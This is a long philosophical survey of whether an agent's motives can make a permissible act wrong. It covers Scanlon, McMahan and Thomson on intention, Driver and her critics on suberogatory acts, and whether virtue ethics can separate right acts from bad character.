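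In his later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon separates an act's permissibility from its *meaning*, the significance the agent's reasons give it for the agent and other people. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) describes Scanlon's example of a Mafioso who for once pays for a restaurant meal, because he feels like showing off. He owes the money, so he acts permissibly, but he shows no respect for the restaurant owner. He is in much the same position as Ross's debtor, though he has a worse character.

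Scanlon accepts that intentions are sometimes relevant. In one of his examples, a woman tells a close friend about her plans to run for office, unaware that the friend intends to run for the same post. In another, a man pours out his troubles to a friend who is thinking about how to turn them into a comic novel. Both listeners act wrongly if they let the conversation go on. Scanlon thinks this is because the speakers would not have confided in them if they had known the truth. On his view, the basic wrong is taking advantage of someone's mistake, and the intention matters only because it is what the speaker is mistaken about.

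### Whether people can choose their reasons

Scanlon also makes an argument like Ross's. He imagines a woman who hates a man but saves his life because, if he died now, his heir would have more money to spend on a political campaign against her. Scanlon denies that she could be required to save him for a better reason, because only the options an agent can choose between are permissible or impermissible, and people cannot choose what to see as a reason. So if she may not save him for her own reason, she may not save him at all, which is absurd.

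McMahan replies that Scanlon's argument proves too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but does not care about her and has nothing to gain. The only reason to save her is that she needs help, and he does not see that as a reason. If he cannot choose to see it, then he cannot choose to save her, and by this argument he does nothing wrong by letting her die. McMahan thinks we should instead blame him for not thinking harder about what matters.

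McMahan also denies that his side has to condemn the woman. Her reason is unattractive, but there is nothing wrong with wanting a political opponent to have less money. A philosopher can forbid people to act for *wrongful* reasons without requiring them to act for admirable ones. This distinction clears the debtor, since avoiding a lawsuit is an acceptable aim. It may also clear Das's rescuer, if he does not plan to deceive the mother. It does not clear the prosecutor, because he wants another person to suffer.

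Even if McMahan's principle condemns the prosecutor, it does not follow that anyone should stop him. McMahan discusses Thomson's example of Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die and plans to give her what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says it is permissible for Alfred to give it to her, but McMahan says it is impermissible for him to do so with the intention of killing her. Yet McMahan thinks that if the medicine were so expensive that Alfred had no duty to give it up, the rest of us should encourage him to "murder" her. Similarly, the public could hope that the prosecutor brings his case even if he acts wrongly by bringing it.

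Alfred's case is weak evidence about malice, though, because he also mistakenly believes the medicine is poison. A loving husband who believed that should not give it to his wife either. The prosecutor has no such false belief, and if he asks what he should do about the guilty man, "prosecute him" seems to be a complete answer.

Cavanaugh disagrees with Thomson more directly. He argues that an agent is someone who performs acts, so a bad agent performs bad acts, just as a bad ballerina dances badly. So if the vengeful doctor is bad enough to deserve Thomson's harsh judgment, her act must be bad enough to be impermissible. But the comparison with dancing is weak, since a ballerina is bad because of how she dances, whereas the doctor may give a perfect injection.

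Cavanaugh accepts that his view leaves the doctor no right option, since she wrongs the patient whether she kills him out of revenge or leaves him in pain. He compares her to a man in Thomas Aquinas who has a duty to give alms but intends to do so out of vainglory. The man acts wrongly if he gives with that intention and violates his duty if he does not give. Aquinas adds that the man can escape this dilemma by dropping the bad intention. Cavanaugh concedes that the doctor cannot immediately drop hers, but thinks she could once have avoided becoming so hateful. This reply preserves the principle that "ought" implies "can" by applying it to her past. Ross could accept that she failed in an earlier duty to cultivate better motives, but he would still say that she should now relieve the patient's pain, and it is hard to see what else anyone would advise.

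In a doctoral thesis, Markoc agrees with Thomson that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, but rejects two arguments for that view. One is that people cannot choose their intentions, and the other is that it would be odd to consult one's intentions when deciding what to do. Markoc accepts the view because the arguments against it fail.

### Telling the truth about a painting

Mill says that the tyrant performs a different act from the ordinary rescuer, whereas Thomson would say that a kind doctor and a vengeful one could perform the same act. To compare their views, we need to know when a different aim makes for a different act.

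Fink gives the example of an artist who asks a friend about a new painting. The friend thinks it lacks originality and says so. He might be trying only to inform the artist, or he might be envious and trying to hurt him. Fink thinks these are two different acts, even if the friend uses the same words, because their aims differ. He says that telling the truth in order to wound is malicious and therefore wrong. Thomson or Scanlon could instead describe both as the same kind of act, telling the artist the truth, done with good or bad intentions.

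Both descriptions are accurate, and neither settles whether the envious friend acts wrongly. "Telling him in order to wound him" sounds wrong and "telling him the truth" sounds innocent because only the first mentions the friend's fault. We still have to ask whether that fault makes it wrong to speak. Similarly, Fink's description of Das's rescuer as saving the child in order to seduce its mother is true, but that does not make the rescue wrong.

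It is more useful to ask what the friend should have done instead. Someone who wants to wound usually chooses cutting words and keeps talking after making his point. If the friend did this, he should have spoken more gently or stopped sooner, and Mill and Scanlon can both say so without judging his motive. If he said exactly what a good friend would have said, only his aim should have been different. Scanlon might still find something wrong, since the artist probably asked only because he trusted his friend to be on his side. The friend would then be taking advantage of that trust, like the man who plans a comic novel.

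Lillehammer thinks we cannot separate some acts from the intentions behind them in this way. In his example, a man tells your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and that the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but he tells it just to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that this is wrong because it is an act of deliberate humiliation, and that nobody who understands the situation needs a deeper explanation. Scanlon could say that the man exploits your vulnerability or makes you worse off. Lillehammer replies that you might be so used to the man's bullying that you no longer care, and could still think it wrong of him to try to humiliate you.

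Lillehammer's example and the racist handshake are both convincing, but neither is much like a rescue. Nobody needs to hear about the talent competition, so the man can give up his bad aim by keeping quiet, at no loss to anyone. The drowning child, the patient in pain and the public the prosecutor serves all need something from the person with the bad motive. The claim that a bad aim can make an act wrong is much easier to believe when there was little reason to do the act.

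This makes the neighbour who declines to join the charity drive harder to excuse than the prosecutor. Like the racist who refuses a handshake, he refuses something that people may normally refuse, and he does so for a bad reason. But the racist's refusal treats a particular person as inferior, and Scanlon regards racial discrimination as a kind of insult. The neighbour, if he is polite, insults nobody. Someone who thinks that his callousness makes the refusal wrong therefore needs an argument beyond the comparison with the handshake.

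### Two meanings of "right"

Some of these disagreements may be about words. Van Zyl thinks this is true of the disagreement over Joe, the doctor who saves a choking diner to impress people in the restaurant, because Slote and Hursthouse tend to use "right" to praise an act, while Mill, Kant and Ross use it for acts that meet an obligation.

She takes this diagnosis from Ross, who thought the two kinds of theory had been "at cross-purposes". Ross cared about both questions. He held that paying a debt in itself adds nothing good to the world, but that paying from a good motive does, and paying from a bad motive makes the world worse.

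Van Zyl also thinks critics of virtue ethics have neglected the question about praise. Soon after meeting Anna in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Count Vronsky gives money to the widow of a watchman killed by a train. Nobody doubts that the gift is right. The important question in the novel is whether he is truly generous or wants to impress people, because much of Anna's fate depends on the sort of man he is.

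Her diagnosis fits the debtor well, since he paid what he owed but deserves no credit for it. It also explains much of the disagreement about Hursthouse.

But it works less well for the word "wrong", because an act that deserves no praise, such as buying milk, need not be wrong. So when Slote says that the malicious prosecutor acts wrongly, he means more than that the prosecutor deserves no praise. In *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011), van Zyl argues that Slote assumes a link between wrongness and blame, and gives no account of right action in the strict sense of an act that is permissible or obligatory. This may be a good reason to reject Slote's wording, but it does not reduce his disagreement with Ross to a misunderstanding, because people can still disagree about whether someone deserves blame for a prosecution that he had a duty to bring.

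The diagnosis does not apply to Sverdlik. He says he is asking whether motives can make an act obligatory, wrong or merely permissible. McMahan, Thomson and Scanlon are also arguing about permissibility. If one of them says an act is impermissible because of its aim and another denies it, they mean the same thing by "impermissible" and cannot both be right.

### The obligations that remain

If virtue ethicists are mainly describing praiseworthy conduct, they could try to do without the concept of obligation. Van Zyl thinks they sometimes can. A virtue ethicist can say that it would have been callous of Joe to watch a man choke, without saying that Joe had a duty to help. Van Zyl prefers this description because she regards helping strangers as an imperfect duty. A deontologist can say that Joe must help some people some of the time, but Van Zyl thinks it is not clear that he must help this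 man now.

That seems too lenient towards Joe. He is a doctor a few steps away from a dying man, and he would miss only a few bites of steak by helping. People have some choice about which charities to support because they cannot support them all, but Joe has no similar reason to save his efforts for someone else.

Van Zyl's argument is stronger where one person has a claim on another. A mother who feeds her child acts well, but she also *owes* the child food. If she fails to provide it, the child can say that she has wronged him, as well as that she is a bad mother. Whether she has wronged him depends on facts about him and their relationship, not on her character. Likewise, a woman whose partner lied to her about having HIV could call him selfish and malicious, but this would leave out that she is his victim.

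Hursthouse might answer that justice is itself a virtue, and that a just person gives others what they are due. But this answer relies on some idea of what people are due. Hursthouse admits that her book has "an obvious gap" about justice, which she leaves to political philosophers to fill.

Van Zyl also argues that we need an idea of fairness before we can praise or blame anyone. Slote holds that a benevolent woman, whom Van Zyl calls Mary, does not deserve moral criticism if she accidentally harms the people she is trying to help. Suppose John blames her anyway, because he has looked into the facts as well as he could and sincerely but wrongly believes that she deserves it. If only motives matter, we have to approve of John's act because he was trying to be fair, even though he treated Mary unfairly. Slote cannot explain the unfairness by John's motive, and without some other explanation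 he cannot defend his claim that Mary does not deserve blame.

Van Zyl suggests that virtue ethicists could treat justice as a set of rules that a community adopts so that its members can live well. Slote could not accept this because he makes virtue fundamental, and van Zyl thinks he might do better to give up words such as "obligatory" and "wrong". Hursthouse could accept it, since she gives virtue a central place without deriving everything from it. Such rules would presumably require the prosecutor to bring the case and the debtor to pay, and neither man would break them by acting from a bad motive.

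## Whether an act can be bad without being wrong

Van Zyl's rules of justice would specify what people owe each other, but someone could keep all of them and still behave badly. A man who never returns a favour and never gives up his seat may break no rule. His behaviour may be *suberogatory*, meaning bad but not forbidden, just as supererogatory acts are good but not required. If some acts are suberogatory, we can call a callous refusal bad without calling it wrong.

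### Driver's window seat

Julia Driver made the case for this category in her article "The Suberogatory" (1992). She traced the idea to Islamic philosophy, and Roderick Chisholm and Judith Jarvis Thomson had earlier discussed similar acts, which they called "offensive" and "indecent". Driver relies on examples that seem to be neither wrong nor morally neutral. Atkins and Nance describe three of them:

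- A train passenger likes to sit by the window, but if he takes the window seat, a happy couple will not be able to sit together. He has a right to take it, but doing so seems worse than neutral.
- A woman once helped a friend move to a new apartment. Now she is moving and the friend is free to help. The friend has no obligation to return the favour, but it seems bad to refuse.
- A healthy woman has several abortions simply because pregnancy would be inconvenient. Driver suggests that a fetus may have value even if it has no rights, so these abortions could be bad without being forbidden. Atkins and Nance hesitate to accept this, because they are not sure that a fetus has this kind of value independently of the woman's attitude toward it.

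Driver calls the passenger's situation "morally charged" because he has no neutral option. Giving up the seat would be generous, and taking it would be bad. She does not think all choices are like this, since it is sometimes "perfectly fine" to leave a supererogatory act undone.

These examples support the claim that a permissible act can have a bad motive. They also show that being suberogatory and having a bad motive are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Trianosky's neighbour stays home from a charity drive, which is normally neutral, and only his reason makes it callous. The passenger just likes the view, which is not a bad motive, but his act seems bad because it separates two people for such a small benefit. We would advise him to sit somewhere else, but we would not advise the malicious prosecutor to drop his case.

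The passenger's attitude seems to matter, though. If he had not noticed that the two people were together, he would still have separated them, but nobody would think badly of him. Perhaps the real fault is that he cares too little about the couple, in which case Driver's example is closer to Trianosky's than it first appears.

In a later lecture, *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver discusses people who insist on their rights when the balance of moral reasons is against it. This describes the passenger without mentioning his motives. But moral reasons also favour most supererogatory acts, so something more must explain why only some refusals are bad. Driver distinguishes between what we can *demand* of people and what we merely *expect* of them, and says that suberogatory acts violate mere expectations. This fits the second example well, since a woman who has helped a friend move can expect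 help in return but cannot demand it. It is less clear what a couple can expect of a stranger on a train.

In *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible*, Harman (2015) makes the more general complaint that moral theories tend to overlook morally important differences among permissible acts.

### Mere wrongs and mere duties

Hallie Liberto argues in "Denying the Suberogatory" (2012) that we can explain Driver's examples without a new category. She thinks each act turns out to be either neutral or wrong once we fill in the details. Suppose the couple announce that this train ride is their last time together before one of them goes to war. Liberto says taking the window seat would then clearly be wrong. She warns philosophers against inventing categories to avoid hard questions about particular cases.

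Liberto thinks Driver overlooks "mere wrongs", which are wrong acts that violate nobody's rights, such as telling an overweight child for no good reason that he is fat. Liberto distinguishes them from rights violations by whether other people should interfere. People have a moral reason to stop someone from hitting a child, but they do not necessarily have a reason to prevent a mere wrong. They also have a reason not to prevent it, so they should not cover the speaker's mouth to stop the insult.

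Atkins and Nance reply that there is always some reason to prevent a forbidden act, though a stronger reason may outweigh it, for example if stopping a man from hitting a child would lead him to do something worse. They add that Liberto's account also changes the meaning of "obligatory". If it is wrong to let a toddler drown, then saving the toddler is obligatory. But if an act can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to prevent it, then the rescue can be obligatory even when nobody has a reason to make the person carry it out, and it is hard to see in what sense the rescue is required.

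They then construct a parallel argument against supererogatory acts:

1. If an act can be wrong when nobody has a reason to prevent it, an act can also be obligatory when nobody has a reason to compel it. Call this a "mere duty".
2. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may then be doing a mere duty, and so may someone who holds a door open for a stranger.
3. We can describe every other supposedly supererogatory act in the same way.
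4. So we have no need for the category of the supererogatory.

Atkins and Nance do not accept this conclusion, and few philosophers would. They use it to show that anyone who rejects the suberogatory for Liberto's reasons should reject the supererogatory too.

The parallel shows that Liberto can't dismiss the suberogatory just by broadening the meaning of "wrong". But her judgments about particular cases are more plausible than the parallel ones. Many people would agree that the passenger ought to give up his seat to a couple about to be separated by war, but hardly anyone thinks that a soldier has to jump on a grenade. The soldier would lose his life and the passenger only a view, which gives Liberto a reason to treat the cases differently. Holding a door is a better example for Atkins and Nance, because it takes almost no effort and still seems optional.

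Some people also think the two categories are not really mirror images, because supererogatory acts are better than duties but suberogatory acts are not worse than wrongs. Driver answers with the example of a soldier who refuses under torture to reveal where his comrades are. He is only doing his duty, but he deserves more praise than many people who go beyond theirs.

We may not learn much about whether an act is wrong by asking whether anyone has a reason to prevent it. As Atkins and Nance point out, there are many ways to prevent something. It might be wrong to gag a man who is about to insult a child, but a good idea to distract him. Likewise, a friend of the passenger could suggest that he sit elsewhere, regardless of whether taking the window seat is wrong or merely bad.

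### Missing the target of a virtue

Rebecca Stangl gives a virtue-ethical account of suberogatory acts in her book *Neither Heroes Nor Saints* (2020). Like Swanton, she thinks virtues have targets. She defines an act as suberogatory if it misses the target of a relevant virtue but is not overall vicious. An act is supererogatory if it is overall virtuous and the agent could have done something less virtuous, or nothing virtuous at all, without acting viciously overall.

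Reid (2024), in a review also called *Neither Heroes Nor Saints*, discusses an example that Stangl takes from Chisholm. A waiter brings a diner the wrong dessert and exchanges it when asked, but the diner forgets to thank him, which is a trivial suberogatory act. If the diner then complains to the manager about the mistake, he commits another. He has a right to complain, but it would be bad to do so. Stangl also considers a version in which the waiter loses his job, and asks whether the complaint is then cruel.

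Reid thinks cruelty is the wrong standard. The diner who complains is inconsiderate, harsh and grasping, and these are vices too. Reid cannot think of an act that clearly fits Stangl's definition, because there seems to be a vice word for even the most trivial failure. People who habitually gossip or whine become petty, even though doing so once may look harmless. He quotes Philippa Foot, who follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that one defect is enough to make something bad.

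This objection depends on the assumption that any vice makes an act wrong. Stangl can agree that the complaint is petty but deny that pettiness alone makes it vicious overall. The point about habits does not help Reid much either. A man who gossips every day may become a worse person, but it does not follow that he acts wrongly each time. Loveless relied on a similar principle about single defects, which was the weakest step in his argument.

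Reid thinks Stangl's most plausible example is the kidney case, which Miller also borrows from Driver. In one version, Stangl thinks that keeping both kidneys would be suberogatory rather than wrong for the man, Roger, because donating one would be risky and burdensome. Reid replies that we need virtues precisely for situations like this. If wise people would judge that Roger has to make the sacrifice, refusing would be vicious. But Stangl can accept this and deny that wise people would judge that he has to, so Reid still needs to show that virtue *requires* the donation and does not merely recommend it.

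Stangl's definition does not fit every permissible act that shows vice. It clearly covers the diner who forgets to say thank you, though he may show no vice at all, and it could cover an act in which some virtue outweighs a minor vice. But suppose Trianosky's neighbour declines to help because he does not care about people in need, and nothing about his refusal is virtuous. If his indifference makes the refusal overall vicious, Stangl cannot call it suberogatory. She could say that his fault is too slight to make the refusal overall vicious, but he would then be a less convincing example of a callous man.

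Stangl's definition also seems too broad. If honesty is a relevant virtue when someone lies to a Nazi to protect a fugitive, the lie is suberogatory by this definition, although most people would think it a good thing to do. Stangl could avoid this by adding that a suberogatory act must not be virtuous overall.

Culak (2025), in *The Suberogatory as Bad Character*, focuses on people rather than acts. He describes people who are disposed to get away with bad acts that are barely permissible, and calls their traits *sub-aretaic*. He says these traits are neither virtues nor vices, and are not *akratic* (giving in to temptation against one's better judgment) either. He defends the suberogatory against Liberto by separating the category from the question of what makes an act permissible. On this approach, Liberto could be right that one of Driver's examples is a wrong act without showing that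 the category is empty.

Culak's description fits a man who takes the window seat, never returns favours and complains about waiters, but always knows exactly how far he can go without acting wrongly. It is hard to see why this man isn't selfish. Trianosky finds a serious flaw in someone very similar, who fulfils every obligation but shows no concern for anyone beyond that. If selfishness is a vice only when it leads people to act wrongly, Culak can say that the man has no vice, but then his acts do not show vice and so are not examples of acts that are both vicious and permissible. If selfishness is a vice even in someone who never acts wrongly, the man's acts are such examples, but his trait is then a vice and not sub-aretaic.

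Both Stangl and Culak therefore describe acts that are neither good nor wrong, but neither shows that an act can be fully callous and still permissible. Their accounts work best for people who fall short of virtue in minor ways.

### Standing on one's rights

When a man who has behaved badly says, "I was within my rights," he may mean that he did nothing wrong or only that nobody was entitled to stop him. Trianosky favours the first reading in the case of a creditor who refuses to forgive a debt, while Hursthouse sometimes favours the second.

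In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya asked people to judge examples adapted from Driver, but did not ask them to choose between these readings. In one example, an airline passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In others, someone does not offer a kidney to a cousin, mows the lawn early on a Sunday, or keeps a raffle prize instead of giving its value to hurricane relief. Participants rated each act on 100-point scales. In one experiment, they rated the less generous acts, on average, about 8 points from neutral toward "wrong" on one scale and 13 points from neutral toward "permissible" on another. Both differences are fairly small, and the answers varied from case to case.

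The results fit either reading. The researchers think people call an act permissible to acknowledge that someone is entitled to do it. If "entitled" means only that nobody may interfere, participants may have thought the passenger had a duty to move. But their use of "wrong" followed their view of his character, so they may have used the word to criticize him rather than to say he had a duty. The experiments do not settle whether "permissible" or "wrong" was the judgment about what he had to do.

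Murray and colleagues suggest that we can ask people to avoid acts that are bad but not wrong, but cannot require them to. Their example is thanking someone, which they think is valuable because people do it without being obliged to. The example is not entirely convincing, since people often say they owe someone thanks.

Driver thinks people can be to blame for an act that is not wrong. She rejects both the view that suberogatory acts are really wrong acts that people have a right to do and the reply that such acts deserve moral criticism but not blame. Her position contradicts Trianosky, who thinks nobody can be to blame without having done wrong. It would also be a problem for Cokelet, who explains wrongness partly through guilt, indignation and blame.

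The disagreement depends partly on what blame is. If blaming the passenger means accusing him of doing something he was not allowed to do, then blaming him contradicts saying that he acted permissibly. But if it means resenting what he did and thinking less of him, there is no contradiction. The woman whose friend refuses to help her move may feel let down, and be less willing to help next time, without thinking that the friend had a duty to help. Participants blamed people for less generous acts in two of the experiments but were unsure in another.

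We can separate the two readings of "I was within my rights" by imagining that the passenger asks beforehand, "I know it would be kind to move, but do I have to?" The answer is "No, but it would be better if you did" on the first reading, and "Yes, although nobody can make you" on the second. The first answer seems right for an ordinary couple, and the second is more plausible if one of them is about to go to war, so each reading may be correct in some cases.

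The same is true of Trianosky's creditor. Insisting on payment may be merely cold if the debtor needs the money somewhat more than the creditor does, but wrong if the debtor would be unable to feed his children. The cases differ in how much the debtor has to lose. The creditor could be equally indifferent in both, and it would still be worse to take money that the debtor needed for food. This is a problem for a virtue ethicist who says that it takes a colder person to ignore a greater need, and that this extra coldness makes the act wrong.

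Reid worries that the idea of the suberogatory encourages people to stop thinking once they know they are within their rights. This is a good reason to be careful about using the idea in moral education, but it does not show that everything people ought to feel bad about is forbidden.

### When a kind person declines

Reid also objects that Stangl has to disagree with the people she admires. People who do heroic things often say that they had to do them, while Stangl says that their acts were supererogatory and therefore optional. Arridge (2025) argues that what morality requires of people depends on how virtuous they are. He uses this view to try to show that heroes are right that they had to act, and that the rest of us are right that we would not have to. He makes the case in an Oxford thesis, *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, and in an article from the same year, *Morality Demands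 More Of You The Better You Are*.

The argument has four steps:

1. Selfless people care less about their own wellbeing when they have strong moral reasons to give some of it up.
2. How much people care about some part of their wellbeing affects how strong a reason it gives them.
3. A good act is optional when the agent's self-interested reasons against it are strong enough to prevent the moral reasons for it from creating a duty.
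4. So a selfless person, whose self-interested reasons are weaker, can have a duty to do something that is optional for a more selfish person.

Arridge imagines two people who each want to buy a snack on their way home from work. Each passes a homeless person at the shop entrance and could give away the money instead. They want the snack equally, but one of them considers her desire less important because of the homeless person's need. She can have a duty to give the money away even if the other person has no such duty.

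This has the surprising consequence that a callous man may be allowed to skip a charity drive that a kind woman has a duty to join. Suppose both decline to join because they would rather spend a quiet evening at home. Suppose also, for illustration, that each has a duty to join unless this preference gives them a reason to stay home with a strength of at least 5. The man cares so much about his evening, even when other people need help, that his reason has a strength of 6, so he may stay home. The woman cares less about her evening because other people need help, so her reason has a strength of 3 and she has a duty to go.

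| Account | The callous man | The kind woman |
|---|---|---|
| Trianosky | Permissible but callous | Permissible |
| Slote | Wrong | Permissible |
| Stangl | Wrong if overall vicious | Permissible, perhaps suberogatory |
| Arridge | Permissible if his evening matters enough to him | Wrong if hers matters too little to her |

On Arridge's account, vice can make an act permissible when it would otherwise have been wrong. Such an act clearly shows a vice without being wrong, but the example is odd because the man escapes a duty by being selfish. Arridge replies that caring about something can strengthen a reason only to a limited degree, just as an amplifier can make a sound only so loud. So even a very selfish man has to save a drowning child when doing so would only get his shoes wet.

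It may also seem unfair to blame the kind woman and not the callous man. Arridge accepts that only she is to blame for declining, but he thinks few people are in a position to blame her. The callous man would be hypocritical to do so, since he stayed at home too. Other people can still dislike him for his selfishness. Arridge compares him to a weak student who hasn't done his homework. A teacher might pity that student but reprimand a more promising one for the same thing.

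The woman might also have a good reason to stay home. If she is exhausted, the evening may matter a lot to her even though she is kind, and Arridge can then say she has no duty to go. She acts wrongly only if she cares little about the evening and stays home anyway.

Whether Trianosky's neighbour acts wrongly depends on what kind of callousness he shows. Arridge's argument is about selfishness, which means caring too much about one's own wellbeing when other people are in need. But the neighbour may instead have no interest in the cause, and indifference to other people does not by itself give anyone a stronger reason to refuse them. If he doesn't care much about his evening either, he has only a weak reason to stay at home, and Arridge would have to say that he acts wrongly by declining.

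The second step of the argument is the easiest to question. Arridge supports it with the example of a mountaineer who would have less reason to take a holiday in Snowdonia if she came to care less about climbing. This is plausible, but loving mountains is not a vice. It is much less plausible that a greedy man has a better reason to keep his money because he is greedy. A critic could accept that people's interests affect their reasons but deny that their vices do. The callous man would then have no more reason to stay at home than the kind woman does.

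Arridge also accepts the troubling implication that if society teaches women to care less about their own interests than men care about theirs, women will on average have more demanding duties. Arridge considers this a form of exploitation, in which selfish men leave their moral burdens to other people. But if the men have no duty to help, it is harder to explain what they are failing to do. It seems more natural to say that the men had the same duties as the women and did not fulfil them.

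## Whether virtue ethics stays unified if it separates wrong acts from character flaws

If a selfish man has the same duties as a generous woman, his character does not determine them. Many virtue ethicists accept this, at least for obvious duties such as saving a drowning child. They can then say that a manipulative rescuer acts rightly and still has a bad character. Critics suspect that explaining the rightness of the act separately from the badness of the character requires two theories, only one of which is about virtue.

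### Three kinds of unity

Someone who calls an ethical theory unified may mean that it has any of these features:

- *A single ground of rightness*: one feature makes every right act right.
- *A common root*: the same thing explains which acts are right and which characters are good.
- *Virtue first*: virtue explains rightness, and nothing more basic explains virtue.

A utilitarian theory can have a single ground and a common root without putting virtue first. On one such view, right acts are those that produce the most happiness, and virtues are the traits that tend to produce it. A philosopher can also put virtue first without a single ground, for example by saying that kindness makes some acts right and justice makes others right.

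Slote claims all three kinds of unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he uses people's motives to explain not only right and wrong but also the value of flourishing, the justice of laws and the rationality of choices. Kawall illustrates a drawback with a benevolent doctor in an isolated village. She gives a hundred people the best available treatment for a mild disease, but an unknown allergy leaves them with severe and permanent injuries. Kawall thinks we can call her act justified, and the doctor blameless, but can hardly call it admirable. Slote has to call it admirable, because he judges it by her motive.

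Zagzebski is almost as ambitious. She defines duties, good ends and good states of affairs through exemplary people, whom we identify by admiring them before we have any criteria of goodness. Unlike Slote, she can say that a badly motivated person acts rightly.

Hursthouse claims less. Copp and Sobel quote her as accepting "some sort of reductionism of the concept of the Right" but not of other moral concepts, such as benefit and the human good. She has a single test of rightness, apart from her exception for tragic dilemmas, and something like a common root in flourishing. It is less clear that she puts virtue first, because flourishing explains which traits are virtues. Followers of Aristotle often reply that flourishing is not a separate goal, since acting virtuously is part of flourishing.

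Swanton says every right act is overall virtuous, but acts can be overall virtuous for very different reasons, so this single ground of rightness does not explain much by itself. She has a better claim that judgments of acts and of people share a common root, because she uses the same virtues for both. *Virtuous and right action* gives up the single ground altogether and argues that virtue ethicists do better to describe acts as kind, petty or brave than to look for one account of rightness.

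Robert Adams, whom the encyclopedia discusses as a follower of Plato, takes goodness as basic, so he does not put virtue first either. He counts virtues among the good things whose value we are most confident of. He thinks obligations arise from the demands that people make on each other in good relationships. On this view, the frightened debtor presumably has to pay because of his relationship with his creditor, whatever his motive.

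### Das's dilemma

Ramon Das's case of the man who saves a child to impress its mother is part of a wider argument. *Virtue Ethics and Right Action* (Das 2015) distinguishes a theory of virtue, which is about how a person ought to be, from a theory of right action, which is about what a person ought to do. Virtue ethicists start from something inside the agent, such as character or motives, but any plausible account of what people should do must consider the world outside them, including the consequences they can foresee. Das would therefore be surprised if anyone could explain either virtue or right action entirely in terms of the other.

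Together with the circularity objection that Kawall takes from Das's 2003 article, this gives virtue ethicists a dilemma:

1. Either the agent's actual motives determine whether an act is right, or they do not.
2. If they do, the man who saves the child acts wrongly, which is hard to believe.
3. If they do not, virtue ethicists have to say what does. The natural answer is that a right act is what a virtuous person would do.
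4. But to say what a virtuous person is like, we seem to need an idea of right action. Benevolence, for instance, seems to be a virtue because it leads people to do right acts such as relieving suffering.
5. So virtue ethicists either give the wrong verdicts or rely on an idea of right action that does not come from virtue.

Slote and Fink accept that the man acts wrongly. Most other virtue ethicists try to avoid this verdict and still say something distinctive.

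One way is to separate what people ought to do from what is right. Borçin's *On the Adequacy of Action Guidance in Virtue Ethics* defends Hursthouse this way, using her example of a philanderer who has made two women pregnant and promised to marry both. One woman finds another man who is happy to support her and her child, and it would now be callous to abandon the second woman. The philanderer ought to marry the second woman, but this is not a good deed that he can be proud of, so it is not "right" in Hursthouse's sense. Borçin likewise says that Das's rescuer does what he ought to do, but that his act is neither right nor wrong.

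This is a reasonable way to use the words. According to Kawall's *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness* (2021), Daniel Russell also argues that critics have misunderstood what virtue ethicists mean by "right action". Van Zyl adds in *Qualified-agent virtue ethics* (2011) that defenders of accounts like Hursthouse's do not all mean the same thing by it. But Das can now ask why the man *ought* to save the child. If the answer is that the child will otherwise die, the explanation does not seem to mention virtue, whichever word we use.

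Borçin defines an act as wrong if and only if a vicious person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. But a vain and manipulative man who wanted to sleep with the mother would characteristically dive in to save the child. The rescue therefore seems to be wrong after all, unless Borçin can explain why only leaving the child to drown is characteristic of vice.

Hursthouse answers the charge of circularity more directly. She thinks we can explain charity by what truly benefits people, without first deciding which acts are right. Relieving someone's pain is good for that person, and a charitable person cares about this. This explanation isn't circular, but it relies partly on what benefits people, so virtue does not come first in the strictest sense. Hursthouse can accept this. By 2006, according to Kawall, she was no longer trying to defend virtue ethics as an entirely separate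 approach and thought the main theories shared a good deal of common ground.

The most radical reply is to stop talking about right action. Talbot Brewer argues that modern ideas of right and wrong retain assumptions from belief in a divine or moral law, or from a contrast between duty and self-interest. Virtue ethicists can then discuss how people should live, and even what they should do, without a theory of rightness. Copp and Sobel think people would still need to know what to do overall when one option is brave but dishonest and another is honest but cowardly. Brewer could answer that one option may still be better than the other. But it seems important that the malicious prosecutor *has* to bring the case, and "it would be better to prosecute" does not quite capture this.

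### Identifying right acts and explaining them

A philosopher can pick out all the right acts without saying what makes them right. In *The Limits of Virtue Ethics*, Timmerman and Cohen (2020) ask readers to suppose that God exists and commands everyone to maximize happiness. People who believe that God's commands make acts right would then agree with utilitarians about every act, but the utilitarians would think an act is right because of the happiness it produces.

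"Because" can also introduce evidence. A woman asked why she thinks it is right to help an elderly person across the street may say, "Because Sharon is an exemplary person and she often does it." Sharon's example is a good reason to *believe* that helping is right, but it does not make helping right. Timmerman and Cohen think Zagzebski's appeal to admirable people is probably of this kind. If so, it does not compete with utilitarianism.

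Testing a theory on the four cases shows only whether it picks out the right acts. If Hursthouse compares only what people do, she can agree with most people about the prosecutor, the debtor and the rescuer. But she would reach the same verdicts if something other than virtue made acts right and virtuous people were simply good at recognizing which acts those are. *Right action and the targets of virtue* points out that her formula could mean either that an act is right *because* a virtuous person would do it, or only that all right acts are ones a virtuous person would do.

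Copp and Sobel accept that there may be a reliable connection between right action and what a virtuous person would do, but they think Hursthouse needs to adjust her formula. An informed and virtuous person would carry an umbrella in the rain, but it is not wrong to leave one at home. They suggest that a right act is one that a fully informed and virtuous version of the agent would want the agent to do, which allows for people with faults to correct, such as a liar who wants to become honest.

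Copp and Sobel think the virtuous version of the agent wants the act *because* it is right, or because of the facts that make it right, such as the danger to a drowning woman, so they do not think that her wanting it explains why it is right. They agree with Philippa Foot that we can call the deeds of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot wicked without knowing what kind of men they were. But they admit that Foot's argument is not decisive. A virtue ethicist could reply that we recognize a massacre as wicked straight away but that its connection with vice makes it wicked, just as people recognized water long before they knew what it was made of.

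Slote answers differently, without claiming that acts are right because virtuous people would do them. In an example Copp and Sobel offer on his behalf, someone sees a desperately thirsty man and gives him a cool drink because it would be compassionate. Compassion explains both what the person does and why it is admirable. But the drink would do the man as much good if a callous person gave it to him, and that good seems to be the main reason to give it.

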